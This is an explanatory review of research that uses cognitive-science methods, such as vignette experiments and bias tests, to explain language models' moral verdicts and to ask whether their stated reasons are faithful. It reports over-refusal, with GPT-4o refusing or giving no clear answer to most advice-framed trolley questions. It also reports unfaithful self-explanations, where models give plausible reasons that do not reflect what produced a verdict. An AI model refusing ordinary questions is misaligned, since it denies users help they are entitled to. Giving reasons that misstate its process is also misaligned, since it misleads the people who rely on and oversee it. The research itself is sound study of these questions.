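# Explaining the moral judgments of language models with the methods of cognitive science

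## What it takes to explain a moral answer

Large language models answer moral questions and usually give reasons for their answers. To find out why a model answered as it did, researchers have borrowed many of their methods from cognitive science, especially the psychology of human moral judgment. Psychologists already knew that asking people for their reasons is not a reliable way to learn why they judged as they did.

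The best-known test case in both fields is the trolley problem, from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. A bystander can throw a switch and send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five leading models on this case and 99 other scenarios. Each model had to return a yes-or-no verdict, a label for the ethical theory behind it, two or three sentences of reasoning and a one-sentence principle. Suppose a model answers that throwing the switch is permissible, chooses the label "utilitarian", and gives the principle that one death is better than five.

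Here the model answers "permissible" and gives the number of lives as its reason. The cause of the answer is whatever in the model's computation produced "permissible" instead of "not permissible". That may have been the number of lives, the many discussions of this exact case in the training text, or a particular phrase in the question. The model would write the same sentence comparing five deaths with one, whichever of these was the cause.

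The label in the example belongs to one of two ethical theories that recur throughout this research. A utilitarian judgment is based on the welfare an act produces, and a deontological judgment on the duties or rules the act keeps or breaks. On many deontological theories, some acts, such as using a person merely as a means, are wrong however good the result. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, explain that philosophers devised these dilemmas because the major theories give different verdicts on them. The theories disagree most sharply about the footbridge version, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge into its path. The number of lives at stake is the same as before, but now the victim's death is the means of saving the others.

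The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues sort moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Haidt holds that cultures differ in how much they stress each one, and that industrialised Western cultures have stressed care and fairness almost exclusively. The account "remains quite controversial", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*. It has still helped researchers check that a set of test cases covers more than harm, and Madur wrote five scenarios for each foundation.

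Researchers can misidentify the cause of a model's verdicts even when the verdicts are easy to count. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, endorsed pulling the lever less often than o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. They wondered whether better reasoning makes models more utilitarian. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich 2026) repeated the test with other wordings. The original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time and refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time. It answered yes 99% of the time when asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, and 100% of the time when the prompt described the scene in full.

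Himmelreich concludes that the low figure came from safety refusals triggered by the request for advice, not from a deontological commitment. That is probably right about the refusals, but the trigger must be more complicated, since the version with the full description apparently still asked for advice. Himmelreich also grants that a behavioural study like this one cannot explain how or why a model reaches a utilitarian conclusion. Calling an answer "utilitarian" describes the option someone picked, but not their motive. Himmelreich cites work by Guy Kahane and colleagues in which people who gave utilitarian-seeming answers to such dilemmas sometimes held rather selfish attitudes, which hardly amount to an impartial concern for everyone's welfare.

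### Faithful and merely plausible reasons

The standard terms come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with a separate component that learns to write explanations by imitating human-written ones. Its explanations will tend to sound right, but nothing in the design ties them to the system's decision. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people will act on it.

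Someone can know that a theorem is true because a teacher said so, and then write a correct proof that played no part in forming the belief. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes the same point about the text that models write before answering, which can give a valid argument for the conclusion without recording the computation that produced it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a coherent rationale shows that a model can generate rationales, but not that it has identified the source of a decision. Such rationales are still useful for summarising a pattern or suggesting a hypothesis.

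Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has the true explanation to compare against. Researchers use proxies instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary from one task or model to another. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises two further problems. First, the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. If it calls flipping the switch permissible in eight runs out of ten, an explanation of that answer doesn't account for the other two runs, so the explanation needs to cover the model's tendency rather than a single answer. Second, asking for an explanation can change the decision, so that the model explains a choice it would not otherwise have made.

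Madur's results suggest that a model's verdict and its stated reason can be only loosely connected. The study compared each model with its reasoning mode off and on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict on 1% of the scenarios and its ethical label on 9%. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed them on 8% and 19%, and the label changed more often than the verdict in all five models. Some of this is surely noise. There were six labels to choose from and only two verdicts, and asking three times in the same mode produced differing labels on 4 to 22 scenarios out of 100, depending on the model and mode. But that noise also makes it harder to treat the label as a record of what produced the verdict.

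### How a language model arrives at a verdict

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Each of the model's layers, of which there are often several dozen, updates this list using information from earlier tokens. The model then uses the last token's final list to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. When a model answers "Yes" to the trolley question, the immediate cause is that the hidden states built up over the question made "Yes" likely. This doesn't explain the answer in moral terms until someone works out what the numbers represent.

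The settings that govern this calculation come from two broad stages of training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They then train it further to act as an assistant, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) report in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* that Llama 2 Chat, a model from Meta, was trained first on 2 trillion tokens of text, then on 27,540 sample questions and answers, and then through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of the model's answers supply a reward signal. Either stage could influence a moral verdict. For instance, a refusal to say whether to push the man off the bridge seems more likely to come from the later training than from anything philosophers have written.

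A model produces its stated reason with the same mechanism as its verdict. *From Plausible to Actionable* discusses Sarkar's argument that a model explains its prediction without access to any information about how it made the prediction. If the model first gives a verdict such as "Yes", it then writes a reason to follow that word, and in human writing "Yes" is usually followed by a defence of yes. A model could therefore argue well for a verdict regardless of what produced it. The argument is not settled, however.

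The hidden states behind a model's verdict remain available while it generates its reason, so an accurate report of how it reached the verdict is possible in principle. But training to predict text does not particularly encourage such a report. Experiments are needed to determine whether models ever introspect in this sense, giving a self-report that is accurate because it draws on the process it describes.

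The reasons a model gives depend partly on whether it writes them before or after its verdict. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 trolley-style choices about whom a self-driving car should save. They told the models either to reason first and then decide, or to decide first and then give reasons. Reasoning written before the decision leaned towards deontological considerations, while explanations written afterwards shifted towards consequentialist ones, which appeal to outcomes. This doesn't show which set of reasons is faithful, if either is, because reasoning first may change how the model decides. But a researcher who collects only one kind will get a biased sample of the reasons models give.

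### What people get wrong about their own reasons

Psychologists distrusted people's stated reasons before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked why, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have little or no access to the processes behind their choices. They thought people instead guess at their reasons, much as an onlooker would, from common beliefs about what usually makes someone choose a thing.

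Critics thought this went too far. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that many of the experiments compared separate groups, so a participant who saw only one condition could not know what difference the other would have made. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report accurately on what they are attending to, especially if they speak while doing the task. The narrower claim that people sometimes sincerely misreport what influenced them has held up better.

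Haidt extended the suspicion to moral judgment in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). Participants heard stories about acts that were offensive but, by design, harmless, such as consensual incest between adult siblings who take thorough precautions against pregnancy. They condemned the siblings and cited the risk of birth defects. When the experimenter reminded them that the story ruled this out, they still condemned the siblings and said things like "I don't know why it's wrong, it just is." Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. In his intuitionist account, people judge quickly by intuition and reason afterward to justify the judgment.

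Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, questioned the assumption that participants accepted the siblings' act as harmless. Many did not, so harm was a good reason for them to condemn it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dominant view today as a hybrid, in which people make many everyday judgments without reasoning but can reason their way to new verdicts in hard or unfamiliar cases. Haidt has also softened his original position somewhat.

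The study closest to the problem with models is Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, which compared the principles people's verdicts followed with the principles they could state. Participants judged pairs of stories that differed in one respect, and then explained why they had judged the two differently. Their verdicts followed three principles: harm by action is worse than harm by omission, harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it. Their explanations generally appealed to action and to contact, but generally not to the difference between means and side effect.

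Both sides of that comparison are open to doubt. Someone who states the action principle may have worked it out afterward from the two stories, so stating it correctly need not show that they were conscious of it when they judged. And *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) pooled the studies of means and side effects and found a small overall difference that depended mainly on personal contact. If so, people who left the distinction out of their explanations were overlooking less than it first appeared. The design has held up better than any single result. It allows that a person can have self-knowledge about one consideration and lack it about another, and the same comparison works for a model.

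### Right answers and the reasons behind them

In *Nature* in February 2026, Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, applied a related distinction to language models. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. As co-author Joshua May told his university's news service, "You can perform well but not understand" (UAB Reporter, 2026). They argue that competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale. Their reasoning seems to be that a model that reaches the right answer by a bad method will fail in cases where that method leads to a wrong one.

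The central obstacle is what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. As *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) puts it, nothing in the architecture of these models guarantees that the process behind a moral output has the same structure as the reasoning the output appears to express. Models have also read the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a good answer to a famous case may be recall. Small changes of format can also reverse an answer. Haas and colleagues propose writing unfamiliar cases and varying their details, some morally relevant and some not. For example, the verdict on a lie should depend on whether someone told it to keep a surprise party secret, but not on whether they told it on a Monday or a Tuesday.

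This test mixes the factual question of whether a detail changed the model's verdict with the moral question of whether it should have, on which reasonable people will sometimes disagree. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) raises roughly this objection to existing measures of competence, which depend on a human standard of good moral reasoning. Judging whether an explanation is faithful requires no such standard. If a model favoured the young over the old and gave that as its reason, its explanation would be faithful even to someone who found the reason appalling.

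Until recently, hardly anyone who studied the ethics of language models checked whether the models' justifications had grounded their verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate models' ethical competence. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 scored them against a reference answer, such as the judgments of crowd-workers. Thirty-three asked the models for justifications and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, nearly always by having people rate it. None of the papers investigated whether the justifications had grounded the verdicts. Raters can judge how plausible a justification is but cannot see the model's computation, so high ratings are not evidence of faithfulness. The survey covered only work on ethics, and its searches ended in July 2025. Research on the faithfulness of written reasoning in general already existed,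 and Snoswell and colleagues urge researchers who evaluate models' ethics to take it up.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers and two others, shows what can go wrong when models are judged on verdicts alone. It points out that a system which perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would also reproduce their mistakes, so we would not call it good at mathematics. In the first experiment, people compared the answers of six models with those of non-philosophers on 12 published vignettes, the short stories that experimenters write for such studies. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any measure. The second experiment used 12 new vignettes that mixed the relevant facts with many irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than people at picking out what mattered. The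 results on the published vignettes had therefore overstated the models' ability, but because the new vignettes were both unfamiliar and cluttered, it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from lost memorisation and how much from distraction.

### Using psychology without assuming a mind

Almeida and colleagues, who reran eight human studies on four language models, give the clearest case for using psychological methods to explain models' moral judgments. Nobody fully understands how the human brain produces a judgment, and people can't reliably report how their own minds work. Cognitive scientists therefore developed indirect methods, which infer the process from how answers change as the questions change. Researchers who study models face much the same problem, because the systems are too complicated to understand by direct inspection and their self-reports can't be trusted. The same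 methods may therefore help, whether or not models have minds. Almeida and colleagues stay neutral on whether they do, but suggest that if models turn out to lack mental states, words such as "intuition" should be read as referring to something functionally similar but fundamentally different.

The main objection is that the same behaviour can have different causes in people and machines. Almeida and colleagues concede that models and people might give highly similar responses through fundamentally different underlying processes. For example, people tend to inflate the causal role of an act when the act is morally abnormal. One explanation is that they imagine how things would have gone otherwise, and that abnormal acts are the ones they most readily imagine not happening. A model might show the same pattern for the same reason, or it might have learned the pattern from many texts in which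 people blame the rule-breaker, with no step that corresponds to imagining an alternative.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, provide evidence that models may match people's moral ratings without judging the way people do. They slightly changed the wording of 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, and the similarity between human and model ratings fell significantly, by an amount that varied from model to model. If the earlier agreement had come from a shared way of judging, it should have survived small edits better.

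The objection is strong against inferring that a model and people share a mechanism because their answers match. It is much weaker against using vignettes to study the model itself. If changing one fact in a story reliably changes a model's verdict, then that fact matters to the verdict, whatever people would have said about the same story. Researchers can also run experiments on a model that no psychologist can run on a person, such as asking it the same question a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts, or altering its hidden states partway through the calculation to see whether the verdict changes.

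## Changing one morally relevant fact in a story

Psychologists test whether a fact affects moral judgment by writing two versions of a story that differ only in that fact and comparing people's answers. Researchers now do the same with language models.

### How a vignette experiment works

The researcher first chooses a factor, a kind of fact that might affect the moral judgment. Psychologists have often studied factors such as whether the agent intended the harm, whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether someone broke a rule.

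In this invented example, the only fact that changes is whether the harm would have happened anyway. A dam is about to burst above a village of forty people. An engineer can open a gate that sends the water down another valley, where it will drown a farmer. In the "avoidable" version, the farmer would have been safe if the engineer had done nothing. In the "inevitable" version, the bursting dam would have drowned the farmer anyway. The question in both is whether it was morally permissible to open the gate.

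Suppose the researcher gives a model each version 200 times, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The model answers yes 104 times to the avoidable version (52%) and 164 times to the inevitable one (82%). Inevitability therefore raises the share of yes answers by 30 percentage points. The margin of error is about 9 points either way, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. The researcher also asks 100 people about each version, and 60% say yes to the avoidable version and 75% to the inevitable one, an effect of 15 points.

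Averaged over the two versions, the model answers yes 67% of the time and people 67.5%. Comparing only these averages would suggest almost perfect agreement, even though inevitability changed the model's answers twice as much as people's. But the gap between the two effects has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the researcher would need more participants before concluding that the effects really differ.

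One pair of stories is not enough either. The effect might depend on something peculiar to dams or farmers, and asking about the same dam another thousand times would not reveal this. The usual remedy is to write many pairs with different settings and average the effect over them:

effect of the factor = average over pairs of [P(yes, fact present) − P(yes, fact absent)]

It also helps to check that the model has understood the story. If its verdict stays the same when the fact is changed, the fact may not affect its moral judgment, or the model may not have inferred that the farmer would have died anyway.

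When the verdict changes, the experiment limits which explanations could be faithful, though it doesn't show what happened inside the model between the question and the answer. If the model's explanation in the example were that its verdicts didn't depend on what would have happened to the farmer without the gate, that explanation would be false.

### What the models of 2023 matched and missed

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, took 144 stories about causation and 62 about moral permissibility from 24 cognitive-science papers, and collected 25 yes-or-no answers from people for each story. Two experts then marked which factors each story contained. For the moral stories, these included whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, whether the agent used personal force (such as pushing someone), and whether the agent's own life was among those saved.

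Nie and colleagues estimated the effect of inevitability by subtracting the average answer for all the stories with avoidable harm from the average for all the stories with inevitable harm. This method is weaker than comparing matched pairs, because stories from different papers differ in many other ways. If the stories with inevitable harm also had more lives at stake, the estimate would combine the effects of both. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of stories may have biased the results.

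Overall, the models agreed poorly with people. The study sorted answers into yes, no and ambiguous, and GPT-4, the best model, agreed with people on about 42% of the moral stories. People were closely divided on 29 of the 62 stories, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47%. GPT-4 looked better on the stories where people had a clear majority view.

The results for individual factors are more useful than the total. GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude v1 were much more willing to permit harm when it was inevitable, and psychologists have found the same tendency in people. Only GPT-4 and ChatGPT shared people's reluctance to permit personal force. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) later found that models were more sensitive than people to personal framing. People were more permissive when the agent stood to benefit, whereas GPT-4 and ChatGPT tended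 to be less permissive.

No model clearly preferred harm as a side effect to harm as a means. This result is hard to interpret. People's preference is small when researchers pool many studies, and 62 stories may be too few to detect a similar one in a model. The models may also have missed the distinction. When Nie and colleagues asked an earlier OpenAI model to label passages as describing a means or a side effect, it was right 58% of the time, less than the 62.5% it would have scored by always choosing the more common label. That isn't conclusive, since people's verdicts can follow this distinction even when they can't state it.

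The causal stories tested the effect of norm violations. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call the event in question a cause when the story contained an abnormal event. The effect was even stronger for OpenAI's text-davinci-003. But people were more likely to pick events that broke a rule about what should happen as causes, whereas text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT were more likely to pick events that were merely unusual.

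Almeida and colleagues kept each experiment intact, which avoids the problem of mixing stories from different papers. One of their eight replications used a well-known matched pair of stories by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In one, a company chairman approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will also harm the environment. In the other, he hears that it will also help the environment. Both times he says he doesn't care about the environmental effect. In Knobe's original study, 82% of people said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

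All four models showed the same asymmetry. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 called the harm intentional every time and the help unintentional every time. Such uniform answers were common across the eight studies, and they complicate comparisons of effect size. Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual answers, so it grows as the spread shrinks.

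People judge a risky act more harshly after learning that it ended badly. In one of the replicated studies, the largest such effect among people was d = 0.83. In GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat, the effects ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. The models were more sensitive to the outcome than people were, but some of the difference arises because the models' answers varied so little, which raises d.

The models matched people's judgments much less closely on consent. People thought consent was valid when a capable adult agreed to something without thinking it through, and if anything slightly more valid than consent given after careful reflection. The models rated the unreflective consent as less valid, which is arguably closer to the usual academic view that consent must be autonomous.

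The mismatch about causation was the most informative because it tested an explanation of the human pattern. In one story, the boss tells Suzy to be in a room at nine and forbids Billy to be there. Both turn up, and a motion detector goes off because more than one person is in the room. People rate Billy as more of a cause than when he is allowed to be there. This fits the theory that people readily imagine a forbidden act not happening. If Billy had stayed away, the detector would not have gone off.

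Suppose instead that one person is enough to set off the detector. If people still imagine Billy staying away, they will notice that Suzy would have triggered it anyway, so breaking the rule should make him seem *less* of a cause, and people's ratings fit this prediction. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat showed signs of the same reversal, but GPT-4 and Gemini Pro still rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause. GPT-4's ratings had the highest overall correlation with people's in this study, but the theory that explains the human ratings doesn't explain GPT-4's. In an experiment that used only the first detector and varied only whether Billy broke the rule, all the models would have behaved like people.

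### Newer models and less familiar dilemmas

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1. They took their dilemmas from MoralChoice, a 2023 collection of short cases in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one case a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, which the researchers reviewed. For this one they were:

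- **Consequentialist:** killing the leader could also prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- **Emotional:** a recording carries the hostages' terrified screams and pleas for help.
- **Relational:** the hostages are "your family".

Each model answered each version 60 times, ten for each combination of three question forms and two option orders. The same subtraction as in the dam example gave the change in each model's probability of choosing the option that breaks the rule. Nearly all the models became more likely to choose it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were strict about the basic dilemmas shifted about as much as the rest, so strictness there is little help in predicting how far context will move a model.

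In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, judgments shifted in the same direction as the models'. People's judgments shifted most when the beneficiary was someone close to them (12 points) and least when the text spelled out good consequences (8 points), which had the largest average effect on the models.

Agreement with people on the basic dilemmas also did not reliably predict whether a model's judgments would shift with context as people's did. GPT-4o mini matched the survey on 65% of the basic dilemmas, while OpenHermes, a small open model, matched it on only 35%. But OpenHermes's shifts correlated more closely with human shifts for the consequentialist and emotional variations. Each correlation is based on at most 20 dilemmas, so the ranking of individual models is weak evidence, but the general pattern is consistent with the arithmetic in the dam example.

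Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no control for additions that carry no moral information. The consequentialist and emotional versions are about ten words longer than the originals, and the extra words all favour the same option. Models also react to wording that should not matter, so some of the shift may come from simply adding a clause. The relational versions add hardly any words, so their effect is easier to attribute to the relationship itself.

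### The same verdict with different motives

A model's moral verdicts can move in the same direction as people's while its other judgments about the same story differ from theirs. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, showed this with a story about a whistleblower. A physician, Dr Schmitt, bills a health insurer for services that nobody provided, and a colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. Depending on the version, Dr Bauer stays silent, tells the hospital's compliance department, tells an outside regulator, or goes to a national newspaper.

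Respondents rated Dr Bauer on 16 traits of moral character and on 12 statements about motive, using a six-point scale. The statements covered a sense of duty, a wish to help others, self-interest, and hostility towards the colleague. The human ratings came from two published samples of 125 and 742 people. For each human sample, Wu and Dreher collected 200 answers from each of five models for every version of the story. Each time, they gave the model an age, gender and student status to resemble the people in that sample.

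The models ranked the four versions of Dr Bauer much as people did. For the smaller sample, average human and model ratings of moral character correlated at 0.90 to 0.95. However, each correlation is based on only four averages and can be high despite a large discrepancy. Llama 3.1 8B's correlation was 0.92, even though it rated Dr Bauer's character almost the same for staying silent (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08).

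The motives differed more. The table shows how much the average rating changes when Dr Bauer reports the fraud in any way instead of staying silent, again compared with the smaller human sample.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
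| Wish to help | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

People thought better of Dr Bauer for reporting and saw duty as a stronger motive. They did not see a stronger wish to help, and they suspected more hostility. Every model rated the wish to help higher, and the models' hostility ratings showed no consistent change. DeepSeek-V3 shows the difference most clearly, because its rating of moral character changed about as much as people's did, but its ratings of kindness and hostility did not change in line with theirs.

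Wu and Dreher also found that, among people, each extra point of perceived hostility went with a moral-character rating about 0.14 points lower, holding the other motives constant. The link was significantly weaker in four of the five models, where it ranged from slightly negative to about zero. Some of this difference could come from how the models used the scale. They gave the maximum score to all three statements about duty in between 45% and 71% of their answers, and relationships are hard to estimate when ratings bunch together.

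If perceived motives help to produce the verdict on character, a person and a model could give Dr Bauer the same favourable rating for different reasons. The person might think Dr Bauer acted from duty but suspect some spite, while the model might see duty and kindness and no spite. Both would rank the four versions in the same order, so their agreement wouldn't show that the same considerations produced their verdicts.

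The study doesn't establish what the causes were, either. Respondents gave all the ratings together, so a model's favourable overall impression of Dr Bauer could have raised its ratings of the good motives. A further vignette experiment could help to separate these possibilities by keeping the report to the regulator the same and changing only whether Dr Bauer holds a grudge against Dr Schmitt. If hostility affects the models' judgments less than people's, the grudge should lower the models' ratings of Dr Bauer's character by a smaller amount.

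Wu and Dreher also tested one change of context. The smaller human sample read about the fraud as a recent event in their own team, while the larger sample read that they had heard about it some time later. The larger sample's ratings of duty were 0.34 points lower. The same change moved the models' ratings by at most 0.07 points. But the two human samples also differed in age and in how the original researchers recruited them, so the framing may explain little of the difference between their ratings.

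### Stories the models may already have read

Published stories also carry a risk of recall, which matched pairs don't remove. If a model's training data includes the story of the chairman's harmful programme, it probably also includes the helpful version and Knobe's percentages, so the model could reproduce the human pattern from memory.

Earlier research had found a correlation of 0.95 between people's ratings and GPT-3.5's on 464 moral scenarios. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) edited 30 of these scenarios, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning. For instance, cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". A good judge should often rate the edited scenario differently from the original.

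A total of 374 people rated either the original or the edited scenarios on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Their average rating moved by 2.20 points per scenario between versions. GPT-4o mini's moved by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18. Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, did little better than plain Llama, at 1.25. On the original wording, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the edited wording, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

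In one striking failure, GPT-4o mini gave nearly the same rating to a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (+3.86) and one to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners (+3.81). People approved of the first (+2.60) and disapproved of the second (−1.35). GPT-4o mini did better when traps for stray cats became traps for rats. Its rating rose from −3.96 to −1.59, though people's ratings rose further, from −2.78 to +1.24.

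Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise according to similar wording, not similar meaning. That would explain the results, but the models could also have treated odd words as typing errors. Many of the edited scenarios are bizarre. In one, someone closes a lift door on an elderly mosquito. The instructions warned that surprising words were not mistakes, but a model may not have followed that warning consistently. Neither explanation requires the model to have memorised the particular scenario, since it could have learned from other texts that sentences about humiliating old men usually describe something bad.

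Whatever the mechanism, the result casts doubt on the inference that a model whose ratings correlate highly with people's on published scenarios is also sensitive to the facts in them as people are. It doesn't undermine the vignette method, since Schröder and colleagues exposed the problem by changing a fact in a scenario and checking whether the rating changed. It also doesn't show that models in general ignore such changes, because the four models tested are now well behind the best available, and the size of their response to the edits varied about threefold.

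Familiarity also does not fully explain why models agree with people. Almeida and colleagues note that GPT-4 closely matched human judgments in a study of deception that was still in manuscript, and most of the models they tested did so in a study of hindsight published only in 2023. Sauter and Schirmer chose MoralChoice partly because its dilemmas are less widely discussed than trolley cases. Nearly all the models they tested had training data recent enough to include MoralChoice, but they found no sign that its dilemmas had been discussed widely enough to supply ready-made answers.

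Memorisation would also explain agreement with the human results better than disagreement. A model that had memorised those results would have reproduced them, including the reversal in Billy's causal rating when one person was enough to set off the detector. GPT-4 did not reproduce that reversal, so memorised results can't have produced its answers to that story.

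## Changing details that should not matter

Psychologists who study bias often change a detail that should make no difference and see whether people's answers change. If reordering the options changes the answers, then order is one cause of those answers, whatever principle people cite. Nisbett and Wilson's stockings experiment used this method.

Suppose a model advises someone to report a colleague's fraud, saying that honesty matters more than loyalty, but advises silence when the same prompt opens with a remark about a bad smell on the morning bus. The principle about honesty applies equally to both prompts, so it can't explain the difference. It may still have influenced both answers, but it doesn't fully explain either.

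Models sometimes change their answers even when the prompt stays the same, so the inference holds only if changing a detail has a larger effect than this background variation. The detail also has to be irrelevant, and people can reasonably disagree about which details are irrelevant.

### Doing nothing and saying "no"

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. The name is a little loaded, because many deontologists think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The word "bias" fits better when someone favours inaction regardless of its consequences.

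The main study of this bias in models is *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). In the first of its four experiments, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models responded to 22 dilemmas. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. Thirteen dilemmas were moral, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. The models were asked either to answer as a person would or to give advice.

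The models were more altruistic than people in the group problems. In the moral dilemmas, they endorsed inaction more often than people did, and Dolan reports that this held whether or not acting would break a moral rule. This counts against the obvious deontological explanation, because following moral rules gives no reason to prefer inaction when acting would break none.

The preference for inaction also affected how altruistic the models looked. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. A researcher who tested only cases where the altruistic option was to do nothing would have concluded that the models were almost perfectly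 altruistic.

The second experiment, with 474 people, repeated the first finding. It also found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was reversed. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. It is contradictory to answer "no" to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call instead of helping?"

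In the third experiment, 491 people and the models judged everyday conflicts adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where users ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The models showed both biases again. The average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

The two biases are easy to confuse because "no" usually means doing nothing. Separating them takes four versions of a question. In this invented case, you have written an email reporting a colleague who faked safety inspections. In two versions, the email is a draft that won't go out unless you send it. In the other two, you have scheduled it, and it will go out tomorrow unless you cancel it.

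| The email is | Question | "Yes" means | "No" means | Model answers yes |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| a draft | Should I send it? | acting, colleague reported | not acting, colleague not reported | 40% |
| a draft | Should I leave it unsent? | not acting, colleague not reported | acting, colleague reported | 50% |
| scheduled | Should I cancel it? | acting, colleague not reported | not acting, colleague reported | 20% |
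| scheduled | Should I let it go out? | not acting, colleague reported | acting, colleague not reported | 70% |

Averaged over the four questions, the model says "no" 55% of the time, chooses inaction 65% of the time and chooses to have the colleague reported 60% of the time. Each figure would be 50% if the model had no preferences, so it leans 5 points towards the word "no", 15 towards inaction and 10 towards reporting. If the model explained its answers by saying that safety outweighs loyalty, this explanation could account for the lean towards reporting, but not for the larger lean towards inaction.

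A researcher who asked only "Should I send it?" and "Should I cancel it?" would get "no" 70% of the time. That is 20 points above an even split, but the researcher couldn't tell how much of that comes from favoring inaction and how much from favoring the word "no".

Other research suggests that the word matters a good deal. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) turned neutral choices between A and B into yes-or-no questions. In English, this raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. In people, the better-known tendency is to agree with whatever the questioner says.

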